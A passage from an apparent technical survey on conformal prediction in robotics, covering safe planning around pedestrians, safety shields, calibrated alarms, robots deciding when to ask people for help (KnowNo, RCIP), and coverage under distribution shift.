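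### Planning once and replanning

The guarantee assumes that the robot's actions don't change how people move. If they do, a tube calibrated without the robot may not contain the path a person takes in response to a particular plan. Lindemann and colleagues consider the assumption approximately true for a self-driving car that drives conservatively, but acknowledge that it can fail when a robot comes too close to a pedestrian.

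The guarantee also requires a feasible plan, meaning one that meets all the constraints. How often the planner has to find one depends on how the planner works, and Lindemann and colleagues prove a theorem for each of two cases.

In the open-loop case, the robot plans the whole mission at the start and makes no further observations. The proof uses the tube of all $T$ discs predicted at time zero, and a feasible plan has to exist only at that time. But the discs for later steps are large, so the robot takes long detours or the planner finds no feasible plan.

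In the replanning case, the robot uses model predictive control, which means it plans ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again with new observations. Because the robot carries out only the first step of each plan, the proof needs only the disc for the next step, which is small. The discs further ahead help the planner avoid dead ends. But the theorem assumes that a feasible plan exists at every one of the $T$ steps, and gives no probability for this. If the planner sometimes finds no feasible plan and does something else instead, the same argument bounds the chance of a violation only by $\alpha$ plus the chance that the planner fails in this way at some step.

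Lindemann and colleagues first tested both versions with ORCA, a simulator that generates paths for pedestrians who avoid one another. They used 2,000 calibration paths, three pedestrians and missions of 20 steps (2.5 seconds). The tube predicted at the start contained the real paths in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6% against a target of 95%. Some excess is expected because the method splits the error rate over the steps. The average cost, which penalised speed as a proxy for distance travelled, was about 11% lower with replanning (367.1) than with the open-loop planner (414).

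The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, to put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians for 30 seconds. The planner divided this time into 60 steps and looked ten steps ahead. The open-loop planner had no feasible plan. The replanning planner violated the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. The pedestrians were inside their next-step discs 99.985% of the time, above the 99.83% that the calibration guaranteed.

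Lindemann and colleagues say that this confirms their theorem, but the planner they ran in CARLA departs from the theorem in three ways:

- They added slack variables, which let the planner break the distance constraint at a price. The simulated car did not move exactly as the planner's model expected, and without slack the planner could have run out of feasible plans. The proof starts from a constraint that holds, so it doesn't cover any step where the planner used the slack.
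- For each look-ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the mission. The radii were similar, but the smallest is still too small for the moments that needed a larger one.
- They divided the 5% error rate by $T=30$ although the mission had 60 steps, because they had only 1,500 calibration paths. Over 60 steps, the union bound then allows a 10% chance of leaving some disc.

The result is good evidence that the modified planner works in this scene, but weaker evidence for the theorem. One violation in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7% (at 95% confidence). In both studies, the team generated the simulated pedestrians' paths beforehand, so the pedestrians couldn't react to the robot and the first assumption held by design.

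### Keeping a safe plan available

*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) removed the need to assume a feasible plan at every step. In a 20-step mission, a robot that predicts again at each step makes 210 predictions: 20 at the start, 19 one step later, and so on. The method calibrates all of these together by applying the worst-step score to all 210 errors, each scaled by the largest error for the same prediction in the training data. With probability $1-\alpha$, every region contains the people whose positions it predicts.

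If all the regions predicted for a given moment contain the person, the robot is safe at that moment if it is outside at least one of them. The planner can therefore use any of these regions, including those from earlier predictions. New predictions can only add to the positions the robot is allowed to occupy, so a plan that is feasible at the start remains feasible until the end.

In a test with three simulated pedestrians and a 90% target, the new planner's regions covered 973 of 1,000 paths. The 2023 method's regions covered 984, so the new ones were a little less conservative. In the run examined in detail, the goal was outside the 2023 planner's predicted danger zone at the start but inside it two steps later, which left that planner with no feasible plan. The new planner could still use the older region, and it reached the goal. Using older regions means the robot may ignore its latest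 prediction. That is harmless when every region is correct, but when one is wrong, the latest prediction is probably the better guide.

*CoCoNav* accepts that the planner will sometimes have no provably safe option, and counts how often. Its planner treats the calibrated margin as a penalty, so it always produces some path. A separate check then tests whether that path keeps the required distance plus the calibrated radius from every predicted position. If it fails, the robot tries a list of fallback manoeuvres, such as holding still or braking while turning, and runs each through the same check. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records the step as uncertified. The radii adapt during the run, and the guarantee concerns the share of time steps at which the robot is too close to someone. That share is at most

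$$\alpha+\text{(share of uncertified steps)}+\text{(share of steps with untracked people)}$$

plus a term that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The theorem puts no limit on the two shares in brackets, so designers have to measure them.

In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. Each set-up had only ten runs, so a single collision changes the collision rate by ten percentage points. In a separate comparison with eight pedestrians, the collision rate was 20%. The check slightly increased the average closest distance, from 0.52 to 0.56 metres, and made the trip about two seconds longer.

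A safety shield goes further. This separate program checks every action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safe one if the check fails. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds shields during operation from conformal regions around moving agents. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent case, a robot arm that works next to a person.

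SARA shield always keeps a way for the robot to stop. At each control step, it takes the robot's next planned step and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a complete stop. It then checks whether any part of the robot could touch any part of the person before the stop. If not, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, the robot continues along the last trajectory that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. If the robot starts at rest, it always has a checked trajectory to follow. This works for an arm because a stopped arm can't hit anyone, but it would work less well for a car in traffic.

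Earlier versions of the shield assumed that a person could move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, following the ISO 13855 standard. Thumm and colleagues replaced this assumption with conformal sets. A neural network uses two seconds of camera images to predict the positions of 13 of the person's joints over the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The nonconformity score is the error divided by that estimate, so the spheres around the predicted joints are larger when the estimated uncertainty is higher. The team calibrated a separate threshold for each joint and each future frame at 99.99%, which takes at least 9,999 calibration examples. Between frames, the spheres grow at 2 metres per second to cover any movement before the next check.

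The team then estimated how often the whole system would fail dangerously. They replayed the predictions that had missed the person's real movement, placing them at random around a robot that was following a recorded pick-and-place routine. Out of 265 billion placements, four led to contact that the shield had judged impossible. The shield runs 900,000 checks an hour. With cautious statistical limits, at most 1.3% of predictions miss, and at most about 8 in 100 billion misses lead to contact:

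$$900{,}000\times 0.013\times 8.1\times 10^{-11}\approx 9.5\times 10^{-7}\ \text{dangerous failures per hour}.$$

| How the shield bounds the person's movement | Median volume of a set (m³) | Joint positions missed, per million | Dangerous failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed limit | 0.686 | 5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold per joint and frame | 0.090 | 160 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
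| Conformal, one threshold for the whole prediction | 0.413 | 1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 | 6,800 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main version's sets are 7.6 times smaller than those from the speed limit, and its failure rate is just below the limit of one in a million per hour that industrial robots of this kind commonly have to meet. The last row shows that without calibration of its uncertainty estimates, the same network would allow up to one dangerous failure every 62 hours. The version with a single threshold has the lowest failure rate, but its largest sets are about twice as large as those from the speed limit.

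These rates hold for the simulation, in which the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour and moves independently of the robot. The team calibrated the system on recordings of one person and tested it on recordings of another, after removing movements faster than 2 metres per second. The main version missed 160 joint positions per million, compared with the 100 its calibration allowed, so even this change of person may have reduced coverage. When the system detects unfamiliar input, it reuses an earlier prediction, which the calibration doesn't cover. Thumm and colleagues describe the failure rate as "necessary but not sufficient" for certification, which also requires backup hardware that the system lacks. In every instance they tested on a real arm, the arm stopped before the person could reach it.

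### Calibrating what people judge unsafe

Sometimes designers can't write down the function $c$, because safety depends on what people find acceptable, for example how close a drone may fly over a table. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch the robot and stop any run that becomes unsafe. The robot's state at that moment, such as its position and velocity, becomes a calibration example.

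Feldman and colleagues use full conformal prediction and score a new state by its distance to the nearest recorded unsafe state. They prove that, with this score, one threshold computed in advance is enough. To compute it, they measure the distance from each recorded unsafe state to the nearest other one and take the value at the usual rank. With 25 unsafe states and $\alpha=0.1$, that is the 24th smallest of the 25 distances. The suspected unsafe region is the set of all states within that distance of a recorded unsafe state. A refined score also uses distances to safe states, which reduces false alarms.

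When the region is used as an alarm, it is guaranteed to miss at most a share $\alpha$ of the runs that the person would have stopped, where a miss means that no alarm came before the stop. In one test, an author watched 200 simulated flights of a drone that used camera images to steer towards a gate, and stopped 45 of them. The average miss rate in repeated tests stayed below $\alpha$.

Making the planner avoid the unsafe region, as it would avoid a tube around a pedestrian, breaks the guarantee. The tube describes where a person will go, which by assumption the plan doesn't affect, whereas the unsafe region describes where this robot tends to get into trouble with its present planner. A planner that stays out of the region gets into trouble elsewhere, where the calibration data have no examples, so the region contains none of the new errors.

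Feldman and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated drone flying among obstacles its planner didn't know about. Here a collision marked a run as unsafe, so no human judgement was involved. They used 25 unsafe examples, $\alpha=0.1$ and 50 test runs for each method:

| Method | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 52% |
| Planner forbidden to enter the region | 32% |
| Planner penalised for entering the region | 30% |
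| Learned risk estimate, with a recovery mode that minimises it | 50% |
| Original planner, with a backup mode that starts on an alarm | 14% |

When the team constrained or penalised the planner, its collisions moved to the corners of the obstacles. The learned risk estimate performed worst of the four modifications. The recovery mode kept the predicted risk low, but the drone still crashed. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recovery mode steered the drone into states unlike any in the training data, where the estimate was wrong. The backup method works better because it leaves the original planner unchanged until an alarm sounds, which keeps the alarm calibrated. The drone steers back towards a recorded safe flight only after the alarm.

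Given the miss rate, the backup method should have a collision rate of about $0.1\times 52\%=5.2\%$ if every alarm leads to a rescue. The observed rate was 14%, so some alarms did not, although in a larger comparison, with 500 runs at each of ten values of $\alpha$, the collision rate was close to this prediction. For a test on a real drone, one author reviewed 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for reasons such as the drone passing too close above a table or flying through a ladder. The team then set $\alpha$ to 0.096, aiming for 5% unsafe flights, and flew the drone 30 times between six pairs of start and goal positions. It flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder.

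## When should a robot act, and when should it ask?

A robot passing a pedestrian can stay clear of every position in its prediction set. But if a robot is told to microwave a bowl and its prediction set includes both a plastic bowl and a metal one, no single action suits both possibilities. The robot has to pick a bowl or find out more, which it can do by asking when it works for a principal.

### Acting on one option, asking about several

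Ren and colleagues call their method KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". If only one of the language model's options stays in the conformal set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot. If the right action isn't listed, the person supplies it.

The program measures the model's confidence in each option by shuffling the options, labeling them with letters and asking the model which letter is correct. It uses letters because the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, so a long correct action could score below a short wrong one.

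In the scene with the two bowls, both stayed in the set, so the robot asked "Which one, plastic or metal?" If the model had given 0.75 to the plastic bowl and 0.15 to the metal one, only the plastic bowl would have reached the cut-off of 0.21, and the robot would have put it in the microwave without asking.

Coverage becomes a guarantee about the task once we assume that people answer correctly. If the correct option is the only one in the set, the robot carries it out. If it is there with others, the person picks it. The robot can fail only when the correct option is missing, so

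$$P(\text{robot chooses the correct action}) \ge P(Y\in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Some of these failures are harmless. When two wrong options remain, the person sees that neither fits and stops the robot. If the only remaining option is wrong, the failure is dangerous because the robot acts without anyone checking.

### Tasks with several steps

For longer tasks, KnowNo uses the worst-step score described earlier, so the coverage guarantee applies to all the steps together. In the calibration data, every earlier action was correct, so a robot that has just put an egg on the wrong plate faces a scene unlike any it was calibrated on. This doesn't affect the completion guarantee, because the robot meets only scenes like those in the calibration data until its first mistake, and that mistake already counts as a failed task. But the guarantee doesn't limit how much damage the robot does after that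 mistake, or how often it asks.

Sometimes more than one action is acceptable. Someone who says "bring me a cola" may be happy with Coke or Pepsi. In such cases, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option in which the model is most confident, so the guarantee is only that the set contains that option. If both colas remain in the set, the robot asks even though either would do. In tasks with several steps, the proof also assumes that the person chooses the acceptable option that the model ranks highest. The robot therefore lists the options in order of confidence, but people may not pick the first acceptable one.

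### What the 2023 tests found

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5. Current models have long surpassed both, so the help rates below are only of historical interest. In the first test, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to the tastes of a simulated person who liked healthy food. The instructions revealed only some of these tastes. In the second, a mobile robot handled single requests in an office kitchen.

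| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Uncalibrated rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Uncalibrated rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | KnowNo with GPT-3.5 | 87% | not run on the robot | 86% of tasks |

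The uncalibrated rule uses the model's probabilities without adjustment. It adds options, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes a set level. To make the comparison fair, the team tuned that level until the rule made the correct plan as often as KnowNo. At an untuned level of 75%, the rule would have asked for help at 87% of the sorting steps.

Calibration therefore saved questions, but it didn't make the robot independent. KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting tasks.

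In the kitchen, the robot made the correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of action. It assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Ren and colleagues name these assumptions as their main limitation.

GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of what the options were. Calibration compensated by producing larger sets of options, so the robot still met its planning target, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

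The completion rate also averages over tasks where the robot asked and tasks where it didn't. With PaLM 2-L, the kitchen robot acted without asking in 33% of tasks and had the wrong plan in 13% of all tasks. If all of these errors happened when it didn't ask, it was wrong in 39% of the tasks where it acted without asking, about the same rate as for the robot that never asks. The true figure is probably lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%. Someone who has watched the robot ask many questions might reasonably assume that it is sure whenever it doesn't ask, but the proof doesn't support that.

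Newer work tries to reduce the number of questions by fine-tuning the language model itself. *CoFineLLM* (2025) imitates calibration within each small batch of training examples and rewards smaller prediction sets. The robot asked for help less often than with earlier methods. Designers still have to calibrate the finished model on data they haven't used for training.

### Limiting questions as well as misses

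If the model's probabilities are accurate, KnowNo produces the smallest possible sets on average, but that doesn't guarantee the fewest questions. Suppose one method always leaves two options, while another leaves one option half the time and three the other half. Both average two options, but the first asks every time and the second only half the time.

Lidard and colleagues address this with Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), which limits the help rate as well as the miss rate. It predicts the person's possible intentions, finds the best action for each, and adds up the probabilities of intentions that lead to the same action. For example, if the sorting robot gives "vegetables" and "produce" a probability of 0.30 each, their shared bin gets 0.60. The robot doesn't need to ask as long as every other bin is below the threshold.

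To choose the threshold, RCIP uses Learn then Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and other statisticians published in 2021. The designers first define a loss $L$ between 0 and 1 for each outcome. The risk of a setting is its expected loss:

$$R(\lambda,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(X,T_{\lambda,\theta}(X),Z)\big].$$

Here $X$ is what the robot observes, $Z$ is the person's true intention and $T$ is the set of actions that remain. The threshold is $\lambda$, and $\theta$ is a temperature that makes the model's probabilities sharper or flatter. Temperature affects how probabilities compare between scenes, which matters because all scenes share one threshold, but it doesn't change the order of intentions within a scene.

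If the loss is 1 when the correct action is missing from the set and 0 otherwise, the risk is the miss rate. If the loss is 1 when more than one action remains, the risk is the help rate.

Lidard and colleagues consider 10,000 settings, combining 2,000 thresholds with five temperatures. For each setting they test, the starting hypothesis is that its risk is above the limit, and they keep the setting only if the calibration data make this hypothesis implausible. Suppose the limit on misses is 15% and there are 400 calibration examples. A setting with 40 misses (10%) has a p-value of about 0.006, so this few misses would be very unlikely if the true rate were 15% or more. A setting with 50 misses (12.5%) is also under the limit in the data, but it fails the test because its p-value is about 0.24.

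Testing thousands of settings means some bad ones will pass by luck. To guard against this, RCIP tests the settings in an order fixed in advance. It begins at a few starting points and moves along the order from each until a setting fails. The starting points share a total error allowance of 1%, so with 99% probability, every setting that passes keeps its risk within the limit. The designers can therefore pick whichever passing setting they like best. Choosing this way misleads a planner whose risk estimates lack this protection.

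To limit both misses and questions, a setting has to pass both tests. In tasks with several steps, designers have to correct the limit on questions, because an early mistake puts the robot in scenes that the calibration data don't cover. The help rate could then exceed the planned rate by up to the miss rate. If designers allow 15% misses and want the robot to ask in at most 40% of tasks, they have to calibrate the help rate to 25%.

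The loss can also reflect how bad a mistake is, with, for example, 1 for a ruined microwave and 0.1 for the wrong soft drink. But a limit of 0.05 on the expected loss would then permit a ruined microwave in 5% of tasks or the wrong drink in 50%, so designers who care about the microwave should set a separate limit for it. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead takes coverage as given and derives the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage allows.

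### How many questions did this save?

In the main simulation, two cars start at opposite ends of an area and must cross it through five parallel hallways, each wide enough for one car. A simulated person randomly picks a hallway for one car. The other car predicts the choice every 20 time steps and can ask.

| Test | Success, RCIP | Success, KnowNo | Help rate, RCIP | Help rate, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
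| Hallways (simulated) | 86% | 87% | 27% | 58% |
| Following a person around a house (simulated) | 86% | 88% | 0% | 58% |
| Sorting household objects (real robot) | 76% | 75% | 87% | 98% |
| Sorting with two arms (real robot) | 75% | 75% | 85% | 93% |

Lidard and colleagues describe the hallway result as "31% less help", but this is a drop of 31 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms. Their summary figure of 8–58% is also in percentage points and matches the table. (A preprint by Lidard and colleagues gives 5–30% in its introduction and 8–87% in its conclusion, with the same results in its tables.) The large reductions in help all come from simulations. On real robots, with GPT-4V as the predictor, RCIP still asked for help in most tasks.

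The two limits can also conflict. Suppose the robot's best guesses are right in 60% of tasks and the designers want 85% success. Even if the robot knew exactly which tasks it would otherwise get wrong, it would have to ask in 25% of them. If $g$ is the share of tasks its best guesses get right and $h$ is the share in which it asks,

$$h \ge 1-\alpha-g.$$

No threshold could meet a 20% limit on the help rate here. In practice, the two limits conflict even when they are looser, because the robot asks for help on some tasks it would have got right anyway, and because the hypothesis tests need a margin. Lidard and colleagues varied both limits in the hallway simulation. As they tightened the limits, fewer settings passed, and eventually none did.

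An empty list is useful because the designers discover it before they deploy the robot. They can then relax a limit or find a better predictor. More calibration data will help only if the margin is the reason the list is empty.

By the same arithmetic, questions seem to explain little of RCIP's improvement in the published results. In the simulated house, the robot that never asked succeeded in 61% of tasks, while RCIP succeeded in 86% with a help rate of 0%. In the hallways, with the better predictor, success was 68% without asking and 87% with RCIP, which had a help rate of 4%. Questions in 4% of tasks can raise the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. Merging intentions may explain much of the difference in the house, where several objects a person might want can be in the same room. Perhaps the paper also counts help differently: in one of the real tests, the help rate per step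 is higher than the rate per task, which couldn't happen if the rate per task were the share of tasks with at least one question. Either way, these results are weak evidence that RCIP is better at choosing *when* to ask.

### Do people give the right answer?

All these guarantees assume that people answer correctly. Without this assumption, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \alpha + P(\text{robot asks and gets a wrong answer}).$$

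If people answer one in ten of the kitchen robot's questions wrongly, its guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to about 78% with PaLM 2-L and about 76% with GPT-3.5. The drop is larger with GPT-3.5 because the robot asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% with PaLM 2-L. A weaker model therefore makes the robot ask more questions and, unless people always answer correctly, fail more often.

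*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of people choosing from a set of options. An expert chooses the right option whenever it is in the set, while a random guesser picks any option with equal probability. KnowNo's proof assumes the person is an expert. A guesser given two options would be right at most half the time.

The best evidence on real people comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered randomised trial. It recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. One group got no help, another saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets. The conformal sets contained the correct answer about as often as the top-three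 lists but were smaller on average.

People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than the other groups in all three tasks, but much less accurate than the sets. On the emotion task, the right label was in the set 91.8% of the time, and people chose it 59.1% of the time. The model's best guess was right 67.2% of the time, so a system that always asked these people would have been less accurate than one that acted on the model's best guess without asking.

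This is probably too pessimistic for robots. The participants were judging what a stranger felt, while a principal asked "plastic or metal?" usually knows which bowl they want. The trial is closer to cases where a supervisor answers for somebody else, which KnowNo allows, or where the right answer depends on something the person answering may not know, such as whether the bowl is safe to heat.

Two findings seem more likely to carry over. The first is that people were less accurate when the set was larger. In a follow-up by Cresswell and colleagues on the emotion task, a less efficient method raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. The second is that conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A robot with a single answer doesn't ask, so the people it asks never see the sets that helped most in the trial.

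KnowNo also relies on people to notice when every option on the list is wrong. Participants in the trial knew the coverage rate, and those who saw conformal sets chose an answer from the set at about that rate, between 92% and 99% of the time depending on the task. This doesn't show that they rejected the sets that didn't contain the right answer.

The benefit of showing people prediction sets also depends on the task. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that on easy images, people did no better with prediction sets than with the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes did worse. Prediction sets gave some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

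People may struggle partly because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. It also doesn't show the consequences of each option. The question "Plastic or metal?" presents the two bowls as equals, and a distracted person might well say "metal". Designers could have the robot add that metal can start a fire, but the calibration doesn't require it.

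An unsure robot can ask a language model instead of a person. *DROM* (2026) uses a small, fast classifier to match spoken requests to a robot's skills, and passes a request to a language model when the prediction set is empty or contains several skills. This saves about 1.2 seconds per interaction on average. Whether the robot handles those requests correctly depends on how often the language model is right, which the classifier's coverage doesn't measure.

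### Intentions that aren't on the list

RCIP requires a list of every intention a person might have. Such lists were easy to write for the experiments: five hallways, three bins, or the 31 possible combinations of five bins. But none of them covers a person who wants the carrot put back in the fridge. Lidard and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the list is finite and that people can state their intention when the robot asks.

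They prefer a fixed list because, when they asked GPT-4V to write its own plans for sorting a carrot, several plans either mentioned objects that weren't there or matched more than one bin. If a person picks one of those plans, their choice still doesn't specify what the robot should do.

KnowNo can handle cases where the right action isn't among the listed options, because the set can include "an option not listed here". But the person then has to supply the action, so the robot meets its target without working out what to do. This would presumably happen more often with software agents, because requests to them seldom come with a short list of possible meanings.

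### Unclear requests and tasks the robot can't do

The kitchen robot sometimes failed even though it had chosen the right action. Asking "which bowl?" doesn't help if the robot can't pick up either one. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) calibrates the robot's judgement about what the person wants together with its judgement about what it can do.

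The robot's control policy, which learned from human demonstrations, first proposes ten possible movements. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each movement, generates the outcomes, and a vision-language model describes them in words. The program merges movements with the same description and adds "none of the above". A second model then compares the options with the instruction, and conformal prediction keeps those above a threshold. The response depends on what is left:

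| Options left | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks a question, adds the answer to the instruction and checks again |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks a person to take over the controls |

When a person takes over, the system records their corrections and learns from them. This changes which movements the robot proposes, so the team has to recalibrate.

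The method depends on the second model noticing when no movement fits. Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements end in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours the right-hand hole and neglects the chance that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the possible intentions $\theta$ first and judge the options under each one:

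$$P(y\mid \text{options},\text{instruction})=\sum_{\theta}P(y\mid \text{options},\theta)\,P(\theta\mid \text{instruction}).$$

If the model gives a 10% chance that the person is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.1, because none of the movements would suit a left-handed person. Whether the robot asks depends on whether 0.1 is above the threshold.

They also require the set to contain *every* acceptable option, while KnowNo requires only one. If someone says "move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins, the robot should ask which one they mean. This makes the robot less likely to guess an unstated preference, but it also asks more questions when the person has no preference.

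The team tested the method on a real arm that placed a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes, and on a simulated arm that placed a nut on a peg. They used 80 calibration cases, half of them with ambiguous instructions, and a target of 85%. These are the success rates for the cup:

| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Control policy alone | 35% | 35% |
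| Uncalibrated model picks the movement | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated model, with questions | 85% | 65% |
| Same, after learning from takeovers | 90% | 80% |

Questions helped mostly when instructions were ambiguous. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by five percentage points. After learning, success averaged 85% for the cup, 72.5% for the block and 67.5% in the simulation. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the world model, which is poor at predicting precise contact between objects.

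The lower figures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the set contains all the acceptable options at least 85% of the time, not that the chosen movement works. The proof also assumes that the world model's predictions of what the robot will do, and the descriptions of those predictions, are correct. KnowNo instead relied on the robot to carry out its plan.

The robot needed a person at the controls less often than with older methods. In the cup task, people intervened for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot called for help if copies of its policy disagreed. In the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. These comparisons count a question as one time step of intervention, which favours a method that asks questions, and people who find questions annoying might count them differently.

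The 85% is also an average over clear requests, ambiguous requests and tasks the robot can't do, in the proportions the team chose for its calibration data. The same robot could have much lower coverage in a household where most requests are ambiguous, or where people often ask for things it has never learned.

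## What if the people differ from those in the calibration data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the population that produced the calibration data and the one the machine encounters in use. A household that makes mostly ambiguous requests is one example. The coverage guarantee fails after a shift because the new case's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Some shifts happen because people react to the machine, but many would happen anyway.

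### How exchangeability fails

The simplest case is a new mix of people. The delivery robot in the earlier example covers 98% of adults but only 38% of children. On a route past a school, where children are 30% of its encounters instead of 5%, its overall coverage falls from 95% to

$$0.70\times 0.98+0.30\times 0.38=0.80.$$

The miss rate has quadrupled, although adults and children walk exactly as before. In another city, behaviour might differ too. If pedestrians there step off the kerb into gaps in traffic where those in the calibration data would wait, the same posture and speed predict a different path.

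Exchangeability can also fail within one population, because observations close together in time depend on one another. Suppose a robot predicts a pedestrian's position ten times a second. If the pedestrian is in an unusual hurry, every prediction has a large error until the pedestrian has gone past. The robot may still reach 90% coverage over the whole day, but just after a miss, the chance of another miss is far above 10%.

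People who teach a robot can change their preferences. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025), a person teaches a robot arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard with a straight stroke. The person later switches to a zigzag, so the recorded demonstrations no longer show what the person wants.

Statisticians have several repairs for these failures. They differ mainly in how much the designers have to know about the shift.

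### Reweighting the calibration data

If designers know how the mix of people has changed, they can make the old data resemble the new population. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration example by the likelihood ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability of evidence } x \text{ in the new population}}{\text{probability of evidence } x \text{ in the old population}}.$$

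For the route past the school, each child in the calibration data gets a weight of $0.30/0.05=6$ and each adult gets $0.70/0.95\approx 0.74$. The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated weight reaches a share $1-\alpha$ of the total, including the weight of the new case. Because the children's large errors now count for more, the radius grows until coverage on the new route, still averaged over adults and children, is back to 95%.

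Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They aimed for 90% coverage and drew the test cases so that some conditions were over-represented. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, coverage was 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Reweighting with the known ratio raised it to 90.8%.

Coverage varied more from split to split after reweighting, because a few heavily weighted examples determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

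$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

If the delivery robot's team has 400 recorded encounters, 20 of them with children, they are worth about 173 on the new route.

The ratio is often easier to get than new calibration data, because estimating it requires observing the new population but not recording outcomes. For example, the team can count the children outside the school without recording where each one walks.

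But reweighting assumes that people who look the same to the machine behave the same in both places. That may hold for the school route but not for the other city, and counting pedestrians wouldn't reveal the difference. The old data must also include every kind of person in the new population. If the team never recorded a wheelchair user, reweighting can't correct for the missing data.

When the outcome is an intention, a different assumption may be more plausible. More people might want the metal bowl in one household than in another, but those who want it ask for it in the same way in both. Statisticians call this label shift, and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues also covers a weighted method for it.

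### Bounding the loss of coverage

Often nobody knows the ratio, but designers have reason to think that the change is gradual. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let them choose fixed weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for the examples they trust more. They prove that

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

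Here $Z$ is the whole sequence of cases, including the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and the $i$-th old one swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so the loss is zero whatever the weights. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases.

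Suppose a robot records one encounter a day for 400 days, and the distribution of how people walk shifts by at most 0.001 in total variation per day. The designers want 90% coverage and weight an encounter from $k$ days ago by $\rho^k$.

| Weighting | Coverage lost, at most | Share of weight on the new case | Finite region at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 1) | 40 points | 0.25% | yes |
| ρ = 0.95 | 3.8 points | 5% | yes |
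| ρ = 0.8 | 0.8 points | 20% | no |

Without weights, the bound guarantees only 50% coverage. With $\rho=0.95$, it guarantees 86.2%. Lowering $\rho$ discounts old examples faster and shrinks the possible loss further, but at $\rho=0.8$ the old examples carry only 80% of the weight, so no finite region can reach 90%. If every old example gets a weight of zero, the method loses no coverage because its region always includes everything.

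Barber and colleagues ran the weighted method on records of electricity use in Australia. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

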